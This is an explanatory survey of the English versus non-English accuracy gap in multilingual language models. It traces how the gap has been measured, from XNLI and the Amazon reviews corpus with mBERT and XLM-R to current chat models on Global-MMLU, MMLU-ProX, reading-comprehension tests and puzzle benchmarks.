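# The English versus non-English performance gap in zero-shot multilingual language models: measured causes and proposed remedies

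## Multilingual models, zero-shot use and the definition of the gap

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that processes text in many languages, sometimes a hundred or more. Such a model usually does a given task better in English than in its other languages. The language gap is the model's accuracy on a task in English minus its accuracy on the same task in another language. Around 2018 researchers measured it on small models that classified sentences, and today they mostly measure it on chat models. The old and new figures are hard to compare, partly because "zero-shot", the usual label for these tests, has changed meaning since then.

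### One network, many languages

Developers first collect raw text, such as web pages or encyclopedia articles, in every language they want to cover. A program called a tokenizer then splits all the text into the units the model reads, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from one shared vocabulary. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) presented XLM-R, a model with a vocabulary of 250,000 units for 100 languages. The languages also share the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A Swahili sentence passes through the same layers as a French one, and XLM-R gets no label identifying the language of either.

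This first stage of training, pretraining, does not require translated text. Google's multilingual BERT (mBERT) learned from the Wikipedias of 104 languages. At each layer, the network encodes a piece of text as a vector of numbers, called a representation. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) point out in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* that nothing in mBERT's training explicitly pushed a sentence and its translation towards similar representations. If a Swahili sentence and its English translation do end up with similar vectors, a rule the network learned on the English sentence has a good chance of working on the Swahili one too.

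The supply of text is very uneven across languages. XLM-R's training set held 300.8 GiB of English and 0.3 GiB of Hausa, a ratio of about a thousand to one in tokens. A language's resource level is the amount of digital text that exists in it. Many researchers estimate this from page counts in web crawls, but Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020) used Wikipedia article counts for *XTREME*, a benchmark of nine tasks in 40 languages.

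mBERT and XLM-R are both encoders. During pretraining an encoder gets sentences with some units blanked out and learns to fill the blanks from the text on both sides. What it produces is representations. To get answers from it, a developer puts a small classifier on top and fine-tunes the network, which means continuing the training on labelled examples of one task. A generative model learns to predict the next unit from the units before it, so it can continue any text, including a question. XGLM, which Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021) describe in *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*, is an early multilingual model of this type, with 30 languages and up to 7.5 billion parameters. Today's chat models are generative as well.

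### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

For an encoder, zero-shot means that fine-tuning included no labelled examples in the test language. Zero-shot transfer means fine-tuning a multilingual model on labelled data in a source language, then applying it to a target language with no further fine-tuning (Philippy, Guo and Haddadan, 2023, *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer*). Conneau and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on roughly 393,000 English sentence pairs and tested it in Swahili on XNLI, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. XLM-R got 73.9% right in Swahili and 89.1% in English. The language gap of a model fine-tuned only on English examples is called its transfer gap.

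Even in this setting, Conneau and colleagues used labelled validation examples from all the test languages to choose which saved version of the fine-tuned model to keep. They conceded that this was not fully zero-shot, but argued that a small amount of such data is often available in practice.

For a generative model, zero-shot means that the prompt contains no solved examples. The convention comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. In that paper, few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 solved examples, one-shot prompts held one, and zero-shot prompts held only an instruction in natural language. A tester using zero-shot prompting does no fine-tuning. To test Swahili, for example, the tester might give the model two Swahili sentences, ask whether the second follows from the first, and score the reply.

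Lin and colleagues tested XGLM on XNLI roughly as follows. They joined the two sentences with the word "right?" and a blank, tried "Yes", "Also" and "No" in the blank, and took the version the model rated most probable as its answer. On a sample of Chinese items, XGLM scored 48.5% with the English connecting words and 33.5%, which is chance, with Chinese ones written by a native speaker. A gap measured by prompting therefore depends on the prompt as well as the language, a problem that fine-tuned encoders largely avoid.

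"Zero-shot" can mean that a model was given no task examples in the target language or that it was given none in the prompt, and results of the two kinds are not directly comparable. XLM-R was fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of English examples of the task before being tested in Swahili. A chat model gets no examples in the prompt, but its developers may have trained it on the same task in several languages, including Swahili. On English XNLI, XLM-R scores 89.1%, while XGLM, which has over ten times as many parameters, scores 55.3%. The most likely reason is XLM-R's fine-tuning, so the difference is not a good measure of how well either model handles languages.

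Studies often report zero-shot results alongside results from two methods that use machine translation. In translate-train, developers translate the English training examples into the target languages and train on the translations. In translate-test, they translate the test input into English and run a model on the translation. *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018) describes the practical drawbacks: its version of translate-train needed a separate classifier for each language, translate-test needs a translation for every input, and both depend on the quality of the translation system.

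### From sentence embeddings to chat models

In 2018 the standard way to make one classifier work in several languages was to train an encoder on sentences paired with their translations (parallel text) until both members of a pair had nearby vectors. *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond* (Artetxe and Schwenk, 2018) applied this approach to 93 languages with 223 million parallel sentences. The encoder compressed each sentence into one vector of fixed length. A second network, the decoder, had to write the translation from that vector alone, so the vector had to represent the sentence's meaning, whatever its language. After training, Artetxe and Schwenk kept the encoder and trained a classifier on English examples only. The classifier scored 73.9% on XNLI in English and 62.2% in Swahili.

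mBERT came out at about the same time and did without parallel text, so the fact that it transferred at all was a surprise. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, tried it on five tasks covering 39 languages and found it competitive with the best published zero-shot method on each. Pires and colleagues fine-tuned it to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses Arabic script, and then tested it on Hindi, which uses Devanagari. It labelled 91% of the words correctly without having seen a single labelled Devanagari word. From English to Japanese the same procedure gave 49%. XLM-R kept the method and enlarged the text, from Wikipedia to more than two terabytes of filtered web pages, and accuracy in Swahili on XNLI went from mBERT's 50.4% to 73.9%.

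All of these scores describe models from 2018 and 2019, the largest of which had about half a billion parameters. They don't indicate how well current models perform in Swahili or Urdu. The experimental designs are less outdated than the scores.

GPT-3 moved attention from fine-tuning to prompting in 2020. Only 7% of its training text was in languages other than English, and its zero-shot answers were much worse than its few-shot answers on tasks such as reading comprehension. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) reported a remedy for the weak zero-shot results, called instruction tuning. A model of 137 billion parameters, fine-tuned on more than 60 datasets phrased as instructions and tested on kinds of task left out of the tuning, beat the zero-shot scores of the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. XGLM, introduced the same year, was trained on a more even mix of languages,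 about a third of it English. Developers of chat models now combine the two approaches by pretraining on many languages and then tuning the models to follow instructions.

### Points, shares and chance

In a hypothetical example, a model takes a test with the same three-choice questions in every language and gets 90% right in English and 70% in Swahili. E is the accuracy in English, L is the accuracy in the other language, and c is the accuracy of random guessing, which is one third here.

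| Measure | Formula | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in points | E − L | 20 points |
| Share of the English score | L / E | 78% |
| Share corrected for chance | (L − c) / (E − c) | 65% |
| Ratio of errors | (100% − L) / (100% − E) | 3 |

The third row corrects for guessing. A model that understood no Swahili would still get a third of the answers right, and the second row would show 37% of its English score. *Multilingual Pretraining and Instruction Tuning Improve Cross-Lingual Knowledge Alignment, But Only Shallowly* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used a formula of this kind to put tests with two, four and five choices on one scale. It divided every model's score by ChatGPT's English score; replacing that with the model's own English score gives the formula in the table. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) instead rescales each score separately, as (score − c) / (1 − c). That turns 90%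 into 85% and 70% into 55%, and the ratio is again 65%. With the same raw scores, the corrected share would be 50% on a two-choice test and 71% on a five-choice one.

Random guessing may also be too low a floor. Conneau and colleagues, who built XNLI, expected a system that sees only one of the two sentences to beat chance, because words like "never" hint at a contradiction. They cited earlier English data on which such a system had scored 53%. If the invented model could score 53% in both languages from such hints alone, the corrected share would drop from 65% to 46%.

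The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. On XNLI, the fine-tuned XLM-R scored 15.3 points lower in Urdu than in English (73.8% against 89.1%), while the prompted XGLM scored 13.4 points lower (41.9% against 55.3%). XGLM has the smaller gap in points, but only because its English score was already much closer to chance. After correction for chance, XLM-R has 73% of its English score in Urdu and XGLM has 39%. Similarly, on *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, only models with low overall scores have small gaps.

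*MultiLoKo* defines the gap as the difference between a model's scores in its best and worst languages, which was almost 50 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hu and colleagues subtracted the average score of all the other languages from the English score, which hides the worst-performing languages. They also warned that scores are not directly comparable between languages when each language has its own test questions, which is the argument for item-matched benchmarks, where the questions are the same in every language.

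Da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, went further and changed only the language of the passage a model reads, keeping the question, the reference answer and the language of the reply fixed. Across five models and 16 target languages, the score fell by 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 17% of the English score. The questions were open-ended and the score counted words shared with the reference answer, so guessing scored almost nothing and no correction for chance was necessary. The size of the gap also depends on the reference language. Portuguese, which has plenty of digital text, scored 0.061 below English, and the average gap in the 16 languages was only 0.016 when measured from Portuguese. Some of the difference between English and Portuguese may come from the scoring, since a model given an English passage can copy the exact words of an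 English reference answer.

Results for current chat models are commonly reported as a share of the English score. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for its Claude models, lists zero-shot results on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with each model's English score set at 100%. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba on this scale, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 94.0% and 87.0%. Without the English accuracies, readers cannot convert these shares into percentage points or error rates, and for strong models the difference is clearer in the error rates. If Haiku 5.5 answered 90% of the English questions correctly (another invented figure), a share of 87.0% would mean 78% accuracy in Yoruba, with more than twice as many wrong answers as in English.

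## XNLI and Amazon reviews: the two classic tests

Hu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that XNLI was probably the most common standard test of transfer between languages. Translators produced its items from one English set, so every language has the same questions. The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus (MARC) instead contains reviews that customers wrote in their own languages, so no two languages share an item. The scores below are no longer current, but much of the research on the causes of the gap relies on these two datasets.

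### The construction of XNLI

XNLI tests natural language inference. Each item is a pair of sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis, and its label is entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral. In one English item, the premise "You don't have to stay there." and the hypothesis "You can leave." are labeled entailment.

Conneau and colleagues built the test set in 2018, using as premises 250 English sentences from each of ten sources, including telephone conversations, government documents, letters and the 1922 novel *Captain Blood*. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label, which made 7,500 pairs. Four other workers then labelled each pair again, and the majority of the five votes became the official label. At least three of the five agreed on 93% of the pairs.

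Professional translators then translated all the sentences into 14 other languages, including French, German, Thai, Swahili and Urdu. They translated premises and hypotheses separately, so that a premise could not affect how its hypothesis was translated, and each translated pair kept its English label. The resulting dataset has 112,500 pairs in 15 languages, with 2,490 development pairs and 5,010 test pairs per language. The only human-written training set is in English and consists of 392,702 pairs from MultiNLI, an older dataset collected by the same procedure.

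Copying the labels is safe only if translation preserves the relation between the two sentences. Conneau and colleagues found a Chinese item in which "upright", which follows from "standing", had been translated as "sitting upright", turning an entailment into a contradiction. To estimate how common such errors were, they had two bilingual annotators label 100 examples each in English and French. The annotators matched the official label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French, so translation into French seems to have made few labels wrong. They did not run the same check for Swahili or Urdu. Translated sentences can also carry traces of the translation process, which may distort the measured gap.

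Conneau and colleagues got the first transfer results from small recurrent networks trained on parallel text, with a separate encoder for each language. Accuracy was 73.7% in English, 67.7% in French and 55.7% in Swahili. They had more than 500,000 parallel sentences for most languages, but only 42,000 for Swahili.

### mBERT and XLM-R, language by language

The XLM-R paper by Conneau and colleagues lists XNLI accuracies for the two encoders that dominated the following years. Both models learned the task from the English pairs only, so each gap in the table is the accuracy lost in transferring the task from English to another language.

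| Language | mBERT (%) | Gap (points) | XLM-R (%) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 82.1 | – | 89.1 | – |
| Spanish | 74.3 | 7.8 | 85.1 | 4.0 |
| French | 73.8 | 8.3 | 84.1 | 5.0 |
| Bulgarian | 68.9 | 13.2 | 84.0 | 5.1 |
| German | 71.1 | 11.0 | 83.9 | 5.2 |
| Greek | 66.4 | 15.7 | 82.9 | 6.2 |
| Russian | 69.0 | 13.1 | 81.2 | 7.9 |
| Vietnamese | 69.5 | 12.6 | 80.8 | 8.3 |
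| Chinese | 69.3 | 12.8 | 80.2 | 8.9 |
| Arabic | 64.9 | 17.2 | 79.8 | 9.3 |
| Turkish | 61.6 | 20.5 | 79.6 | 9.5 |
| Thai | 55.8 | 26.3 | 78.1 | 11.0 |
| Hindi | 60.0 | 22.1 | 76.9 | 12.2 |
| Swahili | 50.4 | 31.7 | 73.9 | 15.2 |
| Urdu | 58.0 | 24.1 | 73.8 | 15.3 |

Averaged over the 14 languages, the gap fell from 16.9 points with mBERT to 8.8 with XLM-R. Only a small part of this drop comes from XLM-R being a much larger network, since XLM-R Base, which has about half as many parameters as the full model, had a gap of 10.3 points. The table's comparison also slightly favors mBERT, because its testers picked the best saved version of the model separately for each language, while XLM-R's testers used one version for all of them. In an earlier model of the same family, picking separately raised scores by 0.6 points on average.

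More individual answers change between languages than the net gap shows, and counting them requires a test with matched items. Hu and colleagues took the development items that mBERT had classified correctly in English and found that it got 71.8% of them right on average in the other languages. On items it had got wrong in English, it did about as well as random guessing. With an English accuracy of about 81%, it therefore lost roughly 23 items per hundred and gained roughly 6, mostly by luck.

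### The Amazon reviews corpus

XNLI has no human-written training data outside English. In *The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus*, Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) provided such data for a simpler task, predicting a review's star rating from its text. They collected reviews in English, Japanese, German, French, Spanish and Chinese from Amazon's sites in six countries, all posted by verified buyers between November 2015 and November 2019. They used a language-detection program to remove reviews in the wrong language, then checked 200 of the remaining reviews per language by hand and found one mistake.

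Each language has 200,000 reviews for training, 5,000 for development and 5,000 for testing. Every rating from one to five stars makes up exactly a fifth of the reviews, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. Keung and colleagues recommended against accuracy as the main metric, because it treats a prediction of two stars for a five-star review as no worse than a prediction of four. They preferred mean absolute error, the average distance in stars between the true rating y and the predicted rating ŷ:

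MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

They fine-tuned mBERT on the English reviews and found an average error of 0.43 stars in English and 0.77 stars in the other five languages. They also published accuracies, which are easier to compare with XNLI's. The middle column below shows mBERT's accuracy after fine-tuning on English reviews, and the last column shows its accuracy after fine-tuning on reviews in the test language.

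| Test language | Trained on English (%) | Trained on the test language (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| German | 48.1 | 62.0 |
| Spanish | 48.0 | 58.9 |
| French | 45.4 | 58.8 |
| Chinese | 39.7 | 55.1 |
| Japanese | 39.0 | 57.2 |

The transfer gap averages 19.3 points. Fine-tuning on reviews in the test language raises the non-English average from 44.0% to 58.4%, which removes about three quarters of that gap. When Keung and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on German reviews instead, it scored 62.0% in German and 46.6% in English, 15.4 points lower. A transfer gap therefore comes partly from changing languages between training and testing, whichever language is used for training.

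About 5 points of the gap remain even when the model is trained in the test language. Some of that may come from differences between the reviews rather than the model's command of the languages. Chinese reviews, for example, are heavily skewed towards books. They are also shorter, averaging 51 characters against 179 in English, although Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing.

Amazon no longer hosts the corpus and has marked it as deprecated in its registry of open data. Many researchers used to download it from Hugging Face, whose *Dataset Card for The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus* now lists it as defunct "due to the decision of data providers". Researchers without an old copy cannot rerun the published experiments or test newer models on the same reviews.

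### How the gap differs between tasks

Hu and colleagues ran the same encoders on every task in the XTREME benchmark, so the gaps can be compared across tasks. Each gap is again the difference between English and the average of the other languages. The question-answering scores count only answers that match the reference exactly.

| Task | Dataset | mBERT gap | XLM-R gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
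| Inference | XNLI | 16.5 | 10.2 |
| Recognising paraphrases | PAWS-X | 14.1 | 12.4 |
| Question answering | XQuAD | 25.0 | 16.3 |
| Question answering | MLQA | 27.5 | 19.1 |
| Question answering | TyDiQA-GoldP | 22.2 | 13.3 |
| Labelling parts of speech | Universal Dependencies | 25.5 | 24.3 |
| Finding names | WikiANN | 23.6 | 19.8 |

The comparison is rough because the languages differ from task to task and four of the seven datasets (MLQA, TyDiQA-GoldP and the two labelling tasks) have different test items in each language. But sentence classification clearly has smaller gaps than question answering. A classifier has to pick one of two or three labels, while a question-answering model has to mark the exact words of the answer in a passage, and missing the boundary by one word counts as a failure.

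XTREME contains no review task. One would expect an even smaller gap on reviews, since one strongly positive or negative word often reveals the rating, whereas inference depends on how two whole sentences relate. An early experiment supports this. In *Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Classification Using Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Eriguchi, Johnson and colleagues trained a translation system on 36 million English–French sentence pairs in both directions. Like Artetxe and Schwenk, they kept only the encoder and trained a classifier on top of it, using English Amazon reviews from an older, smaller dataset labeled only positive or negative. They then tested the classifier on French reviews.

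On reviews, the classifier scored 84.1% in English and 81.3% in French, a gap of 2.8 points. The same recipe applied to SNLI, an older inference dataset, gave 84.4% in English and 73.9% in French, a gap of 10.5 points. The drop is still larger on inference after correcting for chance, with the classifier keeping 79% of its above-chance English score, compared with 92% on reviews. However, the French reviews may have been slightly easier than the English ones. A classifier trained on French reviews scored 85.7% on them, and relative to that score the loss is 4.3 points.

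Eriguchi and colleagues also ran two controls. In the first, the same architecture without the translation training scored 51.5% on the French reviews, close to chance. The second used German reviews to test whether shared word pieces alone could explain the transfer. The vocabulary covered almost all the German text, but the encoder had not been trained on German translations, and the classifier scored only 57.7%.

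*Cross-Lingual Text Classification with Multilingual Distillation and Zero-Shot-Aware Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2022) reports results for the same models on XNLI and on MARC, which uses five ratings. Its baselines are mBERT and XLM-R Base, trained on English examples only, with the predictions of a stronger English model as the training signal. In the four non-English languages that both tests cover (French, German, Spanish and Chinese), mBERT's average gap was 10.7 points on XNLI and 15.8 on MARC. XLM-R Base's average gaps were 7.4 and 8.2. So the claim that reviews have a smaller gap than inference does not hold for MARC, though mBERT's gap there is still smaller than its gaps on question answering.

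The five-star scale explains part of the gap. Telling three stars from four is hard even in English, where mBERT gets barely 63% of ratings right, and a small shift in how positive the model rates a review can change the predicted class. When Keung and colleagues dropped the three-star reviews and used only positive and negative labels, mBERT's error rate was 6.3% in English and averaged 17.4% in the other languages, a gap of 11 points compared with 19 on the five-star task. After correcting for chance, mBERT's average score in the other languages was about 75% of its English score on the two-label task and 55% on the five-star task.

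The other part is probably that the reviews in MARC differ from one language to the next. News classification shows the same pattern. Wu and Dredze fine-tuned mBERT to sort English Reuters stories into four topics, a task that a program can largely solve by matching keywords. Accuracy was 94.2% in English and averaged 71.6% in seven other languages, a wider gap than on XNLI. With training stories in the test language, mBERT averaged 90.8%. An easy task can have a large transfer gap when the texts come from different places. Training data in the test language teaches the model both the task's vocabulary in that language and the habits of its local writers, and these experiments do not show how much each contributes to the improvement.

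Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, removed the differences between the reviews by machine-translating only MARC's English reviews into 15 languages. They did the same with the English items of five other tests. They estimated that the quality of XLM-R's representations, in English or in the target language, barely affected accuracy on the reviews but had a large effect on choosing the ending of a story and answering science questions, both of which need world knowledge. This is the best available support for the view that sentiment transfers easily, but it applies to matched reviews, and MARC's own test sets are not matched. In the same study, translation into English beat direct transfer with XLM-R on XNLI but not on MARC.

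### XNLI by prompting

With prompting alone, the largest XGLM model averaged 46.3% accuracy over XNLI's 15 languages. Chance is 33.3%, and the fine-tuned XLM-R had scored 80.9%. For the XGLM result, Lin and colleagues put English connecting words around the translated sentences, after first trying this on 400 development items in each of four languages.

| Language of the items | English template (%) | Template by a native speaker (%) |
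| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Chinese | 48.5 | 33.5 |
| Hindi | 44.0 | 36.2 |
| Spanish | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Average | 45.2 | 41.7 |

The English template won in Hindi, as it had in Chinese, but clearly lost in Spanish. On XCOPA, a test of cause and effect, the native Chinese template beat the English one by 69% to 63%, so English templates often do better, but this depends on both the language and the task. Lin and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that a template works across languages when its language has plenty of training text, shares word pieces with the others and often appears mixed with them on web pages. They also warned that the English templates might have done well partly because XNLI's test sentences were translated from English.

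The full results show that a gap measured with prompts can be misleading. XGLM scored 39.1% zero-shot in Spanish and 41.9% in Urdu, although it had seen far more Spanish text. GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter version, given the same English template, also scored unusually low in Spanish, at 37.0% compared with 51.2% in French. Adding four solved examples to the prompt raised the Spanish scores to 45.8% for XGLM and 48.5% for GPT-3. The models evidently handled Spanish better than their zero-shot scores suggested, and the template had lowered those scores.

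### What replaced them

By 2019, English scores on XNLI had little room left to improve. RoBERTa, an English-only encoder, scored 91.3% on the English test set that year, while Hu and colleagues estimated human performance at 92.8%. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of examples also stopped being the normal way to use a model. Several later multilingual tests, such as XCOPA and the story-completion test XStoryCloze, come without a large English training set, which suits prompting.

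Both designs have successors among the tests for chat models. Global-MMLU, a knowledge test on which Anthropic reports results for its Claude models, follows XNLI in translating one set of English questions into many languages. MultiLoKo is closer to MARC because each language has its own questions, which are about local topics.

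## How large the gap is in current models

On multiple-choice knowledge tests, the strongest models of late 2026 do almost as well in Hindi or Swahili as in English. The gap is still wide for small models, for languages with very little digital text, and on tasks hard enough that models often fail.

### Knowledge questions

Global-MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions with four options, covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. Anthropic's zero-shot scores for its current Claude models are again percentages of each model's English score. The table lists the models from the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to the strongest, Fable 5.2.

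| Language | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 98.1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| French | 97.7 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Chinese | 97.7 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Arabic | 96.6 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Hindi | 96.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Bengali | 95.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
| Swahili | 94.0 | 96.9 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Yoruba | 87.0 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 98.5 |

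The smallest model scores 1.7 points lower than the strongest on this scale in Spanish and 11.5 points lower in Yoruba. These are close to best-case figures, because Anthropic let every model reason at the highest effort setting before answering. It also excluded unanswered questions and those its safety filters blocked, up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score, so differences of a few tenths of a point, such as that between Fable 5.2's Spanish and Hindi scores, mean little.

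Most of the recent progress has been in the weakest languages. Among the older models that Anthropic still listed in mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 80.3% of its English score in Yoruba and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 52.7%. In Spanish, they already reached 98.1% and 96.4%. These older figures are only roughly comparable with the newer ones because they come from a different translation of the questions, made entirely by professional translators. But the change of translation seems unlikely to account for most of the 34-point rise in Yoruba between two Haiku models.

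Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark* has independent scores for Google and OpenAI models. It uses a shortened version of Global-MMLU and rounds scores to whole points. The models it ranks highest are older than the ones in the table above. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 95 in English, 94 in Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and French, and 93 on average over all languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 94 in both English and French, and the earlier GPT-5 scored 91 in Hindi. Gemini's drop from 95 in English to 93 on average means about 40% more errors, although with rounding the true increase could be anywhere from about a fifth to two thirds.

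### A harder test in 29 languages

*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) translates a harder English test with ten answer options per question, and has the same 11,829 questions in each of its 29 languages. Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated the questions, then criticized and revised its translations, and OpenAI models checked them for serious discrepancies. Professional translators also rated a sample in 15 of the languages.

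The researchers tested 36 models, mostly with five solved examples in the prompt, so the following accuracies are not zero-shot scores.

| Language | GPT-4.1 (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Qwen3-235B, reasoning (%) | Gemma 3 27B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 79.8 | 79.5 | 80.7 | 66.5 |
| French | 75.7 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 63.5 |
| Hindi | 74.5 | 77.5 | 78.7 | 58.4 |
| Swahili | 71.9 | 75.0 | 70.8 | 52.8 |
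| Zulu | 65.0 | 67.3 | 46.4 | 40.7 |
| Yoruba | 53.4 | 57.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Wolof | 43.2 | 58.6 | 36.9 | 8.8 |

The gap is a few points in Hindi for the three larger models and more than 20 points in Yoruba and Wolof for all four. The gap in Swahili is much closer to the one in Hindi than to the one in Yoruba, so "African languages" is not a useful category here. Some of the gap may come from the translations, since the translators rated the accuracy of the Yoruba version 4.06 out of 5 and that of the Chinese version 4.70.

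A single surprising score in the full results, such as a very low one, is weak evidence about a language. The small model InternLM3-8B scored 22.2% in Hungarian and 0.0% in Czech, where random guessing would have scored about 10%. It must have failed to give answers in a form the scoring program could read, which is a different problem from not knowing Czech. The prompt also matters, as it did for XGLM on XNLI. Removing the five solved examples changed GPT-4.1's score by 0.8 points in French but by 21.2 points in Russian.

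Xuan and colleagues also compared four sizes of Qwen3 and concluded that low-resource languages need larger models to reach even moderate accuracy. The gap in Hindi shrank steadily, from 12.1 points at 4 billion parameters to 9.4 at 32 billion. The gap in Wolof first grew, from 53.6 points at 4 billion to 62.0 at 8 billion, and then fell to 45.7 at 32 billion. It grew at first because English accuracy improved while the two smallest models both scored below chance in Wolof.

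All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. DeepSeek-R1's Yoruba score on MMLU-ProX is 72% of its English score, compared with 98.5% for Fable 5.2 on Global-MMLU. Global-MMLU is easier, so the difference overstates the progress. Still, given how much Anthropic's models improved in Yoruba, current models would probably do much better on MMLU-ProX than the 2025 figures suggest.

### Reading a passage in another language

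Knowledge tests consist of short questions, many of which a model can answer from what it learned in English. In August 2026, da Silva and Eicher tested reading instead, by changing only the language of the article, and found an average gap of 0.078. The articles are publications of Jehovah's Witnesses, whose translators work in many languages that other test builders cannot cover without machine translation, such as Fon (spoken in Benin) and Aymara (spoken in the Andes).

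All five models scored higher in English than in other languages. The gap was smallest for GPT-5.6 Terra (0.062) and Gemini 3.6 Flash (0.063), followed by Kimi K3 (0.078) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.084). Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest gap (0.101) and also the best English score (0.489).

The gap measured from Portuguese instead of English is what da Silva and Eicher call the "net" gap. They define it as a language's own gap minus the Portuguese gap, with E, P and L for the scores in English, Portuguese and the other language:

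net gap = (E − L) − (E − P) = P − L

The net gap, which compares scores on each language's articles with scores on Portuguese ones, averaged only 0.016, so about four fifths of the average overall gap appears even in Portuguese, a language with plenty of text. The net gap was largest in Ayacucho Quechua (0.059), Aymara (0.048) and Fon (0.043). In Swahili it was −0.016, so the models scored higher on Swahili articles than on Portuguese ones.

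The gap tends to be larger for languages with less text. Da Silva and Eicher used a published scale that sorts languages by digital resources from class 0 (least) to class 5 (most). Across Portuguese and the 15 target languages with a clear class, the rank correlation between class and gap was −0.594 (95% interval −0.848 to −0.138). The average gap was 0.104 in class 0 (only Fon), 0.085 in class 1, and between 0.063 and 0.070 in classes 2 to 4, so the main difference is between the bottom two classes and the rest. Gaps can also vary within a class. Swahili and Xhosa are both in class 2 but have quite different gaps.

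The average of 0.078 probably understates how much reading ability the models lose. On 36 of the questions, da Silva and Eicher also tested four of the models without an article, and the models scored 0.285 from background knowledge and hints in the questions. Adding the English article raised the score by 0.147, the Swahili article by 0.090, the Portuguese article by 0.087 and the Fon article by 0.006. On this small sample, the models gained almost nothing from reading Fon, but comparing total scores partly hides this because every total includes the 0.285 scored without an article.

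The type of question matters even more than the language. The headline figure covers only questions that require inference, synthesis or a judgment about the article's purpose. The gap was 0.242 on questions asking for a fact stated in the text and 0.044 on questions about the article's purpose. This is likely because a model can often guess what a religious article is for, but has to read it to find a particular name or number.

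Da Silva and Eicher checked two other explanations for the gap. If the models had memorized the English articles, the gap should shrink on articles published after the models' training data ends, but it was slightly larger on those articles (0.086 against 0.076). Scoring answers by shared words could also favor those based on English text. In a blind comparison, human raters preferred the answer based on the higher-resource language in 85 of 138 cases, which suggests that the loss is real. However, raters agreed poorly when they scored answers individually, so the size of the loss remains uncertain.

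### Puzzles and saturation

*XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles with adjustable difficulty. In one, a merchant makes a long chain of trades, each of which multiplies his wealth by one number and adds another. The prompt lists the trades out of order, and the model must calculate his final wealth. In another, the model gets a list of rooms, the keys that lead from each room to the next, and a sequence of keys, and must say which room someone using those keys would end up in. In a third, the model must rank players from a list of match results. A program assembles each puzzle from about five short templates, so native speakers could check every translated template by hand.

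The researchers gave five kinds of puzzle to four models in English and six other languages, about 140,000 prompts in all. On the easiest puzzles the models were right nearly every time in every language, and on the hardest they were almost always wrong. The languages came apart only in between, where accuracy fell sooner in most other languages than in English. To summarize this, Jain and colleagues fitted a curve f of accuracy against complexity c for each language and took the difference at the point c* where the two curves are furthest apart:

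D = f_English(c*) − f_other(c*)

D is designed to measure the worst-case gap, not a typical one. Even two identical languages would rarely get a D of exactly zero, because noise separates the curves slightly at some point. The researchers therefore also estimated D's uncertainty and marked which values were statistically significant.

Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and puzzle, D was 14.9 points in Telugu, 14.1 in Tamil, 13.0 in Hindi, 12.5 in Arabic, 8.5 in Japanese and 5.8 in Chinese. Individual results varied much more. In Hindi, Gemini 3 Flash had a D of 53.5 points on the rooms puzzle and 3.5 on the merchant puzzle. The largest D, 61.2 points, was for the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Arabic on the merchant puzzle.

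GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 25.5 points higher in Chinese than in English on a puzzle about finding the shortest chain of friends between two people. Jain and colleagues link this to Z.ai's emphasis on Chinese in training. Weak performance in English may also contribute, because GLM-5.1 scored higher in all five other languages than in English, though none of those differences is significant.

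Bad translations probably did not cause the gaps, since models scored nearly perfectly on easy puzzles built from the same templates. When the researchers translated the templates for the lowest-scoring languages back into English, the two Gemini models did about as well as on the original English. But the puzzles are very unlike what most people ask a chatbot, and equal scores on them would not show that a model writes equally well in two languages.

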